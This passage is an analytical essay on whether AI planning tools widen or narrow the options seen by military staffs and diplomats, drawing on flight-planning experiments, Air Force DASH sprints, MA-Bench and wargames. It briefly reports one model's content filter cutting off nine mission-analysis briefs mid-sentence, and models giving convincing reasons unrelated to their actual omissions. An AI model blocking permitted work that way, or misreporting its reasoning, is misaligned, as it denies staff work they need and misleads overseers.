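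| Off the screen, in footage that the software had deleted or that would take too long to search | No | The system or the deadline removed the choice |

Only the case in the last row falls outside automation bias. The commander's trust in the machine is not to blame there, because even a commander who distrusted it completely could not have found the target. Whoever designed the software or set the deadline is responsible. Investigators can tell the last two cases apart only if the system records what it discarded.

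Talbert's own example belongs in the middle row because the system obscured the answer but the analyst could still find it. In a training exercise, he played on the enemy side, which used an AI system to monitor a hotel's cameras. The system failed to recognise a lightly disguised role-player who left by a side exit, and it gave that camera a lower priority than others. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk.

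### How an option drops out

Suppose a foreign ministry has to get 400 of its citizens out of a coastal city that is being shelled. The best plan is to hire ferries from a fishing harbour south of the city. An aide asks a language model for a ranked list of options, and the ferry plan can drop out of consideration at several stages.

First, the model may never generate some options. Models repeat some answers very often. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined top-five lists of advice on what to study, which career to choose, what company to start and where to invest. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, and its average position when it appeared was 1.23, so it usually came first. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, so this does not prove bias. But each familiar answer in a five-item list leaves less room for an unusual one.

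Shoppers used to assemble their own short list of brands, which marketing researchers call a consideration set. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) uses the term "generated set" for the list that a model now assembles for them. Both the brands and their order may change when somebody repeats the question, so a brand's absence from one list is weak evidence about its quality.

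The model may also leave out the ferries when it filters a longer list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models choosing among 160 candidates heavily favoured those near the beginning. They still did so when the researchers reversed the numbering, which suggests that the order mattered more than the numbers. If the aide pastes in an alphabetical list of 160 possible departure points, the model could pass over the harbour because its name begins with W.

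The order of a short list usually affects a model's choice less. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose from lists of five hotels. On average, they recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second than when it was first, and 3.7 points less often when it was fifth. Position hardly affected most models' recommendations, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

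Eye-tracking and click records from search engines show that people also favour results near the top. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared language models with participants in Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people chose from 48 songs. Position affected the people more than the models, perhaps because few people read all 48 titles. When the list ran from most to least popular, some of the apparent influence of other people's choices may have come from reading from the top. The comparison did not fully control for differences between the two experiments, and its result may not apply to a minister with three options, who will probably read them all.

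Even someone who reads every option may judge the later ones against the first, an effect known as anchoring. If the list begins with a military airlift that takes 6 hours, the minister may reject ferries because they take 14. If the ferries had come first, the minister might have questioned flying into a city under shellfire. Numbers can also anchor people, so Talbert suggests hiding a system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment.

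Finally, the minister may stop at the first acceptable option, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This is often sensible because looking further takes time, but it is a poor strategy when the first acceptable option is much worse than the best one.

### The flight-planning experiments

The best controlled evidence on early suggestions comes from aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours planned routes around storms.

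Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version, and all of them worked through the same four storms. In the first version, pilots sketched routes on a weather map and the program calculated the time and fuel. The second could also find a route if pilots asked for one and set limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

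| | Sketched routes themselves | Could request a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First storm:** chose the computer's sound route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **First storm:** drew routes on both sides of the storm | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Third storm:** chose the computer's poor route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Third storm:** drew routes in different directions | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

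In the first storm, pilots searched less when the computer gave them a route. All 30 pilots went north, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed further from the storm. They had to zoom in to draw each leg, and the closer view showed how near the storm would be, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a route from the computer looked at it on a national map, saw no problem and accepted it. This did no harm, because all the northern routes were reasonable.

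The computer helped in the second storm. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map and did not realise they would face a headwind. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

The third storm scenario tested how pilots responded when the computer was wrong. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested flying between two severe storms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically given this route chose it, compared with one of the ten who only sketched routes. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.30).

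Nine of the ten pilots who received the poor route had also drawn a route in another direction, so they had not accepted it blindly. Several had drawn the better western route but rejected it only because they noticed moderate turbulence on its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without examining its risks as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

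The third storm is therefore better evidence that people misjudge the options they see than that they consider fewer options. In the first storm, pilots searched more narrowly, but with no bad result. A narrow search and a poor choice may have occurred together in the third storm among pilots who could request a route, since only three of them looked in different directions and three chose the poor route. The published totals do not show whether the pilots who chose the poor route were the ones who had not looked in different directions.

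The three groups made similar decisions in the fourth storm, which left fewer sensible routes. So the effect of a suggestion depended on the problem as well as the software.

Smith (1997) studied 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. An early suggestion changed how they assessed the situation and compared alternatives, and a poor one could push them strongly towards a poor decision.

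The computer in these experiments suggested one route at a time, whereas a language model can offer several options at once. Layton and colleagues thought that several options might help. For example, if the program drew the best route on each side of the storm, pilots would have to compare them and might notice the doubtful forecast. But the researchers also warned that people might fixate on the computer's suggestions and miss a better route it had not drawn.

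### When a list helps and when it hurts

A short formula shows when that warning matters. For the evacuation, let *h* be the chance that the model lists the ferries. If it does not, *s* is the chance that the staff look beyond the list, and *g* is the chance that their search then finds the ferries. The chance that the staff consider the ferries at all is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s* × *g*

Suppose the staff would think of the ferries 70 per cent of the time without a model. With a list, they look beyond it only one time in ten (*s* = 0.1), but when they do, they are as likely to think of the ferries as before (*g* = 0.7).

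| | Calculation | Chance of considering the ferries |
|---|---|---|
| No list | | 70% |
| Good list (*h* = 0.8) | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 81.4% |
| Poor list (*h* = 0.4) | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 44.2% |

The good list raises the chance by 11 percentage points, and the poor one lowers it by 26. The list has to include the ferries about 68 per cent of the time for staff who use it to do as well as unaided staff.

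Staff can make up for a poor list by searching beyond it. If they always did so, the chance would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82 per cent, slightly higher than with a good list and a staff that seldom looks further. They would match their unaided performance if they searched beyond the poor list about 71 per cent of the time.

The formula also applies to the dispute over the triage trap. A low *s* is automation bias if the staff could search beyond the list but trust it too much. If the deadline leaves no time to search, or the records needed to find the ferries are gone, *s* or *g* is zero no matter how sceptical the staff are.

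These numbers are invented, and the experiments in this section did not measure *h* for military or diplomatic plans. *h* probably varies between problems, as a model's accuracy does. *g* may also fall once people have read a list, because the first option can influence what else they look for. The plans that a model misses may also be hard for people to think of. People can also consider the best option and not choose it, as the pilots who drew the western route and rejected it did.

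### Five staffs, one list

Now suppose that five staffs work on the evacuation separately: the embassy, the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and two allied governments. If they work without a model and their ideas are independent, all five miss the ferries with a chance of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If they all read the same list from the same model, the chance is

(1 − *h*) × (1 − *s* × *g*)⁵

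| | One staff considers the ferries | All five staffs miss them |
|---|---|---|
| No lists | 70% | 0.2% |
| One good list for all five | 81.4% | 13.9% |
| One poor list for all five | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| Five independent good lists | 81.4% | 0.02% |
| Five independent poor lists | 44.2% | 5.4% |

The shared good list makes each staff more likely to consider the ferries, raising the average from three and a half of the five staffs to about four. But the chance that no staff considers them rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 7, because an omission from the list affects all five. A ministry that tested the model on a single staff would see the improvement but not the greater risk that every staff misses the same option.

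Real staffs fall between these cases. Officers who attended the same college may share blind spots even without software, so 0.2 per cent is probably too low. Staffs who use the same model will not always receive the same list, because models often give different answers to the same question. If the staffs use models from different companies, the result depends on how similar the models' lists are.

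### How similar are different models' ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same question were also more than 80 per cent similar on average.

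Those figures seem higher than they should because Jiang and colleagues compare them with answers to unrelated questions, which were only 10 to 20 per cent similar. Any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In the current version of their paper, they acknowledge that this is not a matched comparison.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer test, comparing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question. For example, one might describe time as a river and another as a thief. These pairs were still about 70 per cent similar, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them were more than 80 per cent similar. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some repetition of ideas remains after allowing for the similarity between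 answers with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors for time, written by 15 models, by what each compared time to. About 80 per cent used a river, and the rest were spread across many less common comparisons, including a glacier, a candle and a pickpocket. If the ministry's question followed the same pattern, most models would offer the airlift first, but some would mention the ferries if asked often enough.

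When the researchers asked models for startling imagery, or told them to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Rewording a question may therefore make the most common idea less frequent without adding many new ones.

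This doesn't show that models are less varied than people, because people have also long compared time to a river. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared the two in *We're Different, We're the Same* by asking 102 people and seven models from different developers to list creative uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning, two people's lists differed by an average of 0.74 and two models' lists by 0.46.

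Part of the gap came from the way the models wrote. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the gap narrowed, with people at 0.85 and models at 0.71. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the best score raised their figure from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure. Taken individually, the models' ideas were about as original as people's, so a commander who read one list would have no reason to suspect that other headquarters were reading something similar.

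Those models date from 2024, and newer ones give a more mixed picture. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models and found that they tend to say similar things in different words. A ministry could easily mistake this for independent agreement. If one model proposes "air extraction" and another "an emergency airlift", the ministry still has only one idea to consider.

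Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models from five developers to see how the variety in their answers changed between 2024 and 2026. On the usual embedding measure, which compares whole answers, the difference between models shrank by 10 per cent. On a sentence-by-sentence comparison, which agreed better with human judgments of meaning, it grew by almost 10 per cent. Individual models became more repetitive on most measures. A ministry that wants more variety may therefore gain more by consulting a second company's model than by asking the first one again, although the study used mostly small models and general questions.

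*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that widespread use of the same AI systems would make commanders think too much alike to recognise deception or surprise. The research on similarity makes this plausible, but most of it concerns everyday questions and creative exercises. Trials of military planning software are more directly relevant.

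### Human advisers also shape the menu

Leaders have long chosen from lists that other people prepared. In November 1964, a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, drew up options on Vietnam for President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, record three options, none of which was withdrawal: continue the existing policy, bomb North Vietnam hard and quickly, or increase the pressure gradually while offering to talk.

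People can also narrow their own choices without an adviser. In the third storm, only one pilot chose the poor route without a suggestion. He planned one leg at a time, always picking the next leg that avoided the nearest bad weather, so he committed to the eastern route without ever comparing it with the western one. He later said the western route was clearly better.

The fair comparison for a model's list is the list the staff would have written themselves, not every conceivable option. If the model includes the best option 80 per cent of the time and the staff would think of it 70 per cent of the time, the model does better. Talbert accepts that narrowing is an old problem but argues that AI speeds it up.

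Unlike Bundy's group, a model can serve many governments and headquarters at once, so its omissions can spread widely. It is also harder to question. Johnson could have asked Bundy, who was in the room when the group wrote the list, why withdrawal was missing. If officials ask a model why it left out the ferries, it may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the omission.

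## Do AI planning tools give military staffs more choices or fewer?

AI planning tools give military staffs more plans much sooner, but trials have not yet shown that commanders get more real choices. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The Air Force did not report how many of the plans were fundamentally different from each other, or how many a commander seriously considered.

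### From orders to a plan

American staffs usually plan an operation in this order:

1. The staff studies its orders, the intelligence and the commander's guidance, then states the problem. This step, called mission analysis, covers the tasks, the limits on what the force may do, the known facts, the assumptions and the risks.
2. The staff drafts several courses of action.
3. Officers test each one in a wargame against the enemy's likely responses.
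4. They compare the plans that survive, using criteria the commander has set.
5. The staff recommends one, and the commander approves, changes or rejects it.

Marine Corps University teaches that a plan must pass two sets of tests. The first requires it to be suitable, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable. A plan is distinguishable if it differs in some important way from the others, so a staff should not offer three versions of the same attack that differ only in their start times. The commander chooses the second set, which may include risk, casualties, speed, supply and politics.

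Staffs can now use a language model at any of these steps, and a mistake at the first affects the rest. If the model's summary leaves out a ban on flying over a neutral country, the staff may waste hours on plans that break it, and if the model invents such a ban, nobody will draft the plans it rules out.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis. Each model read the staff documents for ten invented crises and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words on each. Another language model marked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts. The best model passed 62 per cent of the items.

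| What the brief had to contain | Average pass rate across models |
|---|---|
| Facts stated in a single document | 58% |
| Conclusions that combined several facts | 49% |
| Judgments that no document stated | 33% |
| Limits on what the force must or must not do | 72% |
| Analysis of forces and resources | 41% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, a table in the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A planner who needs to know whose airfields are available cannot use that phrase. Claude Fable 5.1 had a different problem. Its content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, including all of its briefs for one crisis.

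Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells military planning software. They had no human briefs for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write one, so nobody knows whether a human staff would beat 62 per cent.

### The Air Force's sprints

The best-known trials of planning software are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers have about two weeks to build tools, and the Air Force compares their results with those of its battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. After the first sprint, in summer 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

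The second sprint covered a narrow task, choosing the best available weapon to destroy a known target. Major General Robert Claude gave the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times as fast per course of action but produced only about three times as many.

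The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 30 times more options than people working alone. It adds that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Neither account explains the gap between three times and 30 times, but they may have defined an option differently.

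Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for each problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would fail. The department said that a single adjustment would have raised the rate above 90 per cent, which would leave fewer than 30 failures. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as picking a sensor that did not suit the weather. Software could rank the 300 and show only the best three, but the ranking would then determine which options the commander saw.

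The third sprint, in September 2025, tested full courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to work on unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action and AI systems took less than one. The figures of 97 and 48 per cent come from this sprint.

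Comparing those two percentages is unfair because the 97 per cent is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent appears to cover all the human plans. The Air Force runs the programme and also judged the plans, and it does not say in its account whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, not for problems that also involved ships and electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was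 ready for operational use.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described.

It is unclear how much of this evidence concerns language models. The department describes the second sprint's tools only as AI "microservices", small programs that each do one job. Ohlund's comments on the third sprint suggest that some tools used language models, but neither account identifies which ones.

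*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force member led a joint crew in the most recent DASH sprint while researchers measured workload. Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' attention. That would give a commander more choices only if the staff used the freed attention to look for different plans.

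### Thirty variants of one plan

In the evacuation example, suppose a model offers 30 plans for flying the 400 citizens out. The plans combine five departure times, three types of aircraft and two flight paths, and they all use the city's only airport. The runway has a 70 per cent chance of staying usable, and if it does, each plan has a 90 per cent chance of working.

A human staff offers three plans instead: an airlift, the ferries and a road convoy. Each has only a 50 per cent chance of working.

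| Plans available | Calculation | Chance that at least one would work |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 30 airlifts | 0.7 × 0.9 | 63% |
| All 30 airlifts | 0.7 × (1 − 0.1³⁰) | 70% |
| Airlift, ferries and convoy | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |

The other 29 airlifts add only seven percentage points to the chance of success because one shell on the runway would stop them all. The three different plans have a better combined chance, although each is less likely to work than any of the 30 airlifts. The calculation overstates that combined chance by treating the plans' risks as independent, since heavy enough shelling could stop all three.

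Variants of a plan still have some value, because leaving at 3 a.m. may be much safer than leaving at noon. Whether two plans count as different also depends on who is choosing. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. These approaches are real alternatives for an officer ordered to destroy the target, but they are all the same option for a president deciding whether to bomb at all.

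### Language models in exercises

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises involving Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. In a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have.

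The players noticed the flaw after 30 minutes, yet one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the first plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed changes and nearly made the team lose the game. The flaw is consistent with the MA-Bench results, in which models did poorly on forces and resources.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, student strategists had to propose a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the leap of reasoning that a new situation requires, and that no amount of prompting would help.

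One omission by a 2024 model is too little evidence for that conclusion. Taiwan is also a poor example of something without precedent, since it comes up constantly in writing about conflict between China and the United States. The exercise does show that a model may fail to fill a gap in a staff's thinking when nobody asks it to look for one. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence anecdotal.

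*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test, run with help from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a simulated site using five units, including a drone, a guard and an armed team. Each person completed four sessions, facing 5 or 14 threats with or without an assistant based on language models.

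| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 threats: investigated | 100% | 96% |
| 5 threats: resolved | 80% | 76% |
| 14 threats: investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| 14 threats: resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

Only the fall from 83.6 to 67.1 per cent was statistically significant. With the assistant, people failed to investigate about two more of the 14 threats. Eye-tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and less time watching the site, which may explain the difference.

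The assistant's design also hid alternatives from participants. One model wrote a complete plan that they never saw, a second turned it into a suggested next step, and a third answered questions. Participants could have asked for other ideas, but they averaged about one substantial question per session. Most of the advice seemed credible to the researchers, although the assistant once invented a second armed team. The models are now old, the task was simple and the participants were new to it, so officers with a better tool might do better than they did.

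The published accounts of these trials say little about variety:

| Trial | Number of options | Differences in kind | Options seriously considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second DASH sprint | Counted | Not reported | Not reported |
| Third DASH sprint | Reported only as more than people produced | Not reported | Not reported |
| War College exercises | Not counted | One missing subject noticed | Described in anecdotes |
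| Site protection | One next step at a time | Not measured | Attention to the assistant measured |

### The case for the tools

A hurried staff may give its commander very little choice. Suppose it offers three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being workable, as in the third sprint. If those chances are independent, the commander has at least two workable plans only 47 per cent of the time. If each plan has a 97 per cent chance, that rises to 99.7 per cent. A tool's plans may share a flaw and fail together, so its real advantage is probably smaller, but it could still be large.

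Software also handles large amounts of new information better than people do. In the third sprint, people and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Of the steps in the MA-Bench table, the models also did best at identifying limits on the force, although they still missed more than a quarter of those limits.

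A tool may suggest methods that a particular staff has never used. One participant in the third sprint had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. A list that includes jamming the enemy's radar gives someone like that a different kind of plan to consider. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, another participant, called some outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point. A staff that starts with a decent draft has more time to improve it or look for alternatives.

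### The case against the tools

A fast AI planning tool can produce bad plans faster than people can reject them. Subtle errors, such as the choice of the wrong sensor, are the worst because it takes an expert to find them, and the experts on a staff are already busy. A commander may be worse off with ten plans, three of them unworkable for reasons nobody has noticed, than with two plans that the staff understands.

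The plans may also be conventional, because models tend to repeat common ideas. An enemy who can buy a similar model can ask it what the Americans are likely to do. A plan that passes every feasibility test may still fail because the enemy expected it.

The most serious objection is that a staff learns less when a model does the planning. Officers who have argued for a day about a river crossing know why they rejected the northern bridge and what would make them reconsider. If the southern bridge collapses during the attack, they can change the plan quickly. Officers who received the plan from a model in eight seconds have only its text and whatever reasons the model gives. Wilcox and Metcalf say that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally. If a staff has not done this, a commander who questions it may find little reasoning behind the plan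 to examine.

Much of the disagreement is about what staffs do with the time they save. They could understand the problem better than before if they spend it testing and arguing about plans, but if they use it to decide sooner, the commander gets a faster decision without that debate. An advertisement for an e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers both benefits, but a staff that spends all the saved time on extra tests has not planned any faster.

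### What a trial would have to measure

A useful trial would follow the options from the software to the commander. An invented result shows why the first two numbers are not enough:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Plans produced | 30 |
| Plans that would work | 27 |
| Different kinds of plan | 3 |
| Kinds with at least one workable plan | 2 |
| Kinds the commander discussed before deciding | 1 |

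The Air Force could truthfully report 30 options, 90 per cent of them workable, although the commander had considered only one kind.

Researchers would need to assign staffs at random to work without an AI planning tool, with one from the start, or with one only after drafting their own plans. All three groups should get the same deadline and equally well-prepared data. Each problem should include a good but unusual option, to show which staffs find it, and a tempting plan with a hidden flaw. Afterwards, the commander should question the staff and then change the situation, to test whether the officers understand their plan well enough to adapt it.

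Judges should not know which plans came from software. There should be several judges, because experts disagree about military plans. Four planners who marked the same 190 items for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues split two to two on 26 of them. The judges would also have to agree beforehand on what makes two plans different in kind, perhaps by using the "distinguishable" test that staffs already know.

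A trial of planning tools should use problems that a model cannot answer from memory. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave language models and military officers descriptions of ten battles with the names, dates and places removed. The models could not identify any of the battles. The study compared reasoning about cause and effect, not the variety of plans, but a trial could remove identifying details in the same way.

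The main obstacle to a trial is the number of staffs it would need. Researchers would have to count staffs instead of plans, because plans from the same people are not independent, and neither are thousands of options from the same tool. In the earlier evacuation example, a poor list cut the chance of considering the ferries from 70 to 44 per cent. With one problem per staff, a trial would need about 57 staffs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop that large, and about 220 per group to detect the good list's smaller benefit, a rise from 70 to 81 per cent. Giving small teams several short problems each would cost far less, but a team of three may not behave like a headquarters of 300.

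## What changes when a leader or diplomat takes a model's advice?

Leaders and diplomats usually can't check a model's advice against a known answer, and they may never learn whether it was right. Only a few studies have looked at people in these roles or close to them. Some found that security experts were wary of AI, while players in a wargame said they would often have adopted its ideas. None of these people made a decision with a real model's advice in front of them, so the studies can't show how often a leader would follow a bad recommendation.

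### No answer key

The West Point cadets could check each aircraft against a guide, but a president deciding whether to send ships through a blockade has no such guide. If the ships get through, the rival may have been bluffing all along, or may have meant to fight and then lost its nerve, and if they stay in port, nobody finds out what would have happened.

Such decisions are also rare, which makes it very hard to learn how reliable an adviser is. After *n* similar, independent cases without an error, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below

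1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An officer who has checked 300 of a model's target identifications and found no mistakes can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. A foreign minister who has seen the model give good advice in three crises can only be equally confident that the rate is below 63 per cent. At one crisis every two years, it would take 600 years to observe 300 crises.

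Acting on a forecast about a rival government can also change what that government does, whereas labelling an aircraft hostile doesn't change which side it is on. If a model predicts an attack and the minister mobilises the army, the neighbour may attack because of the mobilisation, and the model will seem to have been right. If the mobilisation deters the neighbour instead, a correct forecast will look like a false alarm.

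Leaders have an advantage over a lone drone operator because other people advise them too. A general, an ambassador and an intelligence chief can all contradict the model, provided they did not get their own views from it.

### One more voice at the table

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024) describes a workshop that Chivvis and Kavanagh ran for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. They gave technology and regional experts an invented crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They then offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences.

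The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. The assistant became "just another voice in the process", and they needed reasons to trust it, as they would with any person. The discussion suggested several ways AI could slow decisions down, although Chivvis and Kavanagh had expected it to speed them up, as Pentagon leaders had promised.

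The experts at the workshop asked questions about the assistant, as a leader's advisers should, but this was an easy test because the assistant did not exist and they had little else to do. They might have asked fewer questions with a fluent answer on the screen and a president waiting. Chivvis and Kavanagh report a discussion, but no vote or decision that would show how much weight the group finally gave the assistant.

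The same experts could imagine deferring to an AI. One compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and an analyst might well hesitate to contradict Kissinger. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore think that AI could reduce or worsen groupthink, in which a group settles on one view without testing it. Much depends on how capable people already believe the system is when the crisis starts.

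Language models could also shift influence between departments, a problem that has little to do with anyone's trust in machines. The departments with the most money will probably build the best systems, and in Washington that means the Defense Department. If its model becomes the one everybody consults, the military view of a crisis could gain influence without any general having to argue for it. A diplomat would then be debating the Defense Department's assumptions without knowing where they came from.

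### Two councils and one crisis

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame that George Mason University ran in December 2023, which compared people directly with a model. Nine people played the second-ranking officials who prepare decisions for the US National Security Council, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine roles. In the scenario, an American destroyer broke down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surrounded it. Over three turns of about 40 minutes each, China blocked trade routes and moved troops close to Kinmen and Matsu, two small islands that Taiwan controls. A third team played China and responded separately to the human players and to GPT-4.

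| | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|
| Stranded destroyer | Allowed limited lethal force to reach it | Allowed force only in defence |
| Blocked trade routes | Prepared naval escorts for merchant ships | Relied mainly on diplomacy |
| Sanctions | Massive, on whole sectors of China's economy | Limited, on military commanders |
| China's last move | Backed down | Invaded the two islands |

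The last row is only weak evidence in favour of the human council. The game ran once, and the same tough line might have led to war on a second attempt. American staff of the institute that ran the game played China, and the organisers had not fully separated them from the human council's discussions. GPT-4 also did not answer some of the questions, and the organisers chose not to repeat them.

The game still shows that a less aggressive model does not always give safer advice. Unlike the models that escalated in other wargames, GPT-4 was the cautious side, and the China team took its caution as a lack of commitment to Taiwan. GPT-4 also mostly kept its initial priorities, while the people moved from the immediate incidents to longer-term aims.

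Each council missed options that the other proposed. GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had. It never proposed the naval escorts, which the human players remembered from the "tanker war" between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. A council with both lists would have had more to choose from, but if GPT-4's long list had come first, the players might have spent their half-hour of discussion on it and never thought of the escorts.

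After the game, the human players said that if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested GPT-4's extra ideas, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them. This is the best evidence from these studies that senior officials might welcome a model's help. However, the players were describing what they would have done, and the ideas were mostly sensible precautions that few people would object to, such as an evacuation plan. The game did not test whether the players would have spotted a bad idea among the good ones.

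### What experts and officers report

Security experts seem more reluctant to use force when they know that AI, rather than people, analysed the intelligence. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) reports this result from two survey experiments in which US national security experts responded to invented crises. Asking them about military action comes closer to measuring a choice than asking about trust would, but their choices had no consequences. The study also predates the use of language models to analyse intelligence.

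The experts' reluctance was not necessarily a mistake. Hesitating over a report of an imminent attack may prevent a war if the report is false, but may lead to deaths if it is true.

Although the experts were wary of machines, they thought an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than an accident involving only human operators. Such accidents may also be hard to interpret. Experts at the Carnegie workshop who considered a China that had handed decisions to an AI system could not tell whether a hostile move was deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that officials who know a rival is using AI will tend to assume that the rival intended the outcome.

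The main evidence on senior officers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, with nine features varied at random. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

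| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

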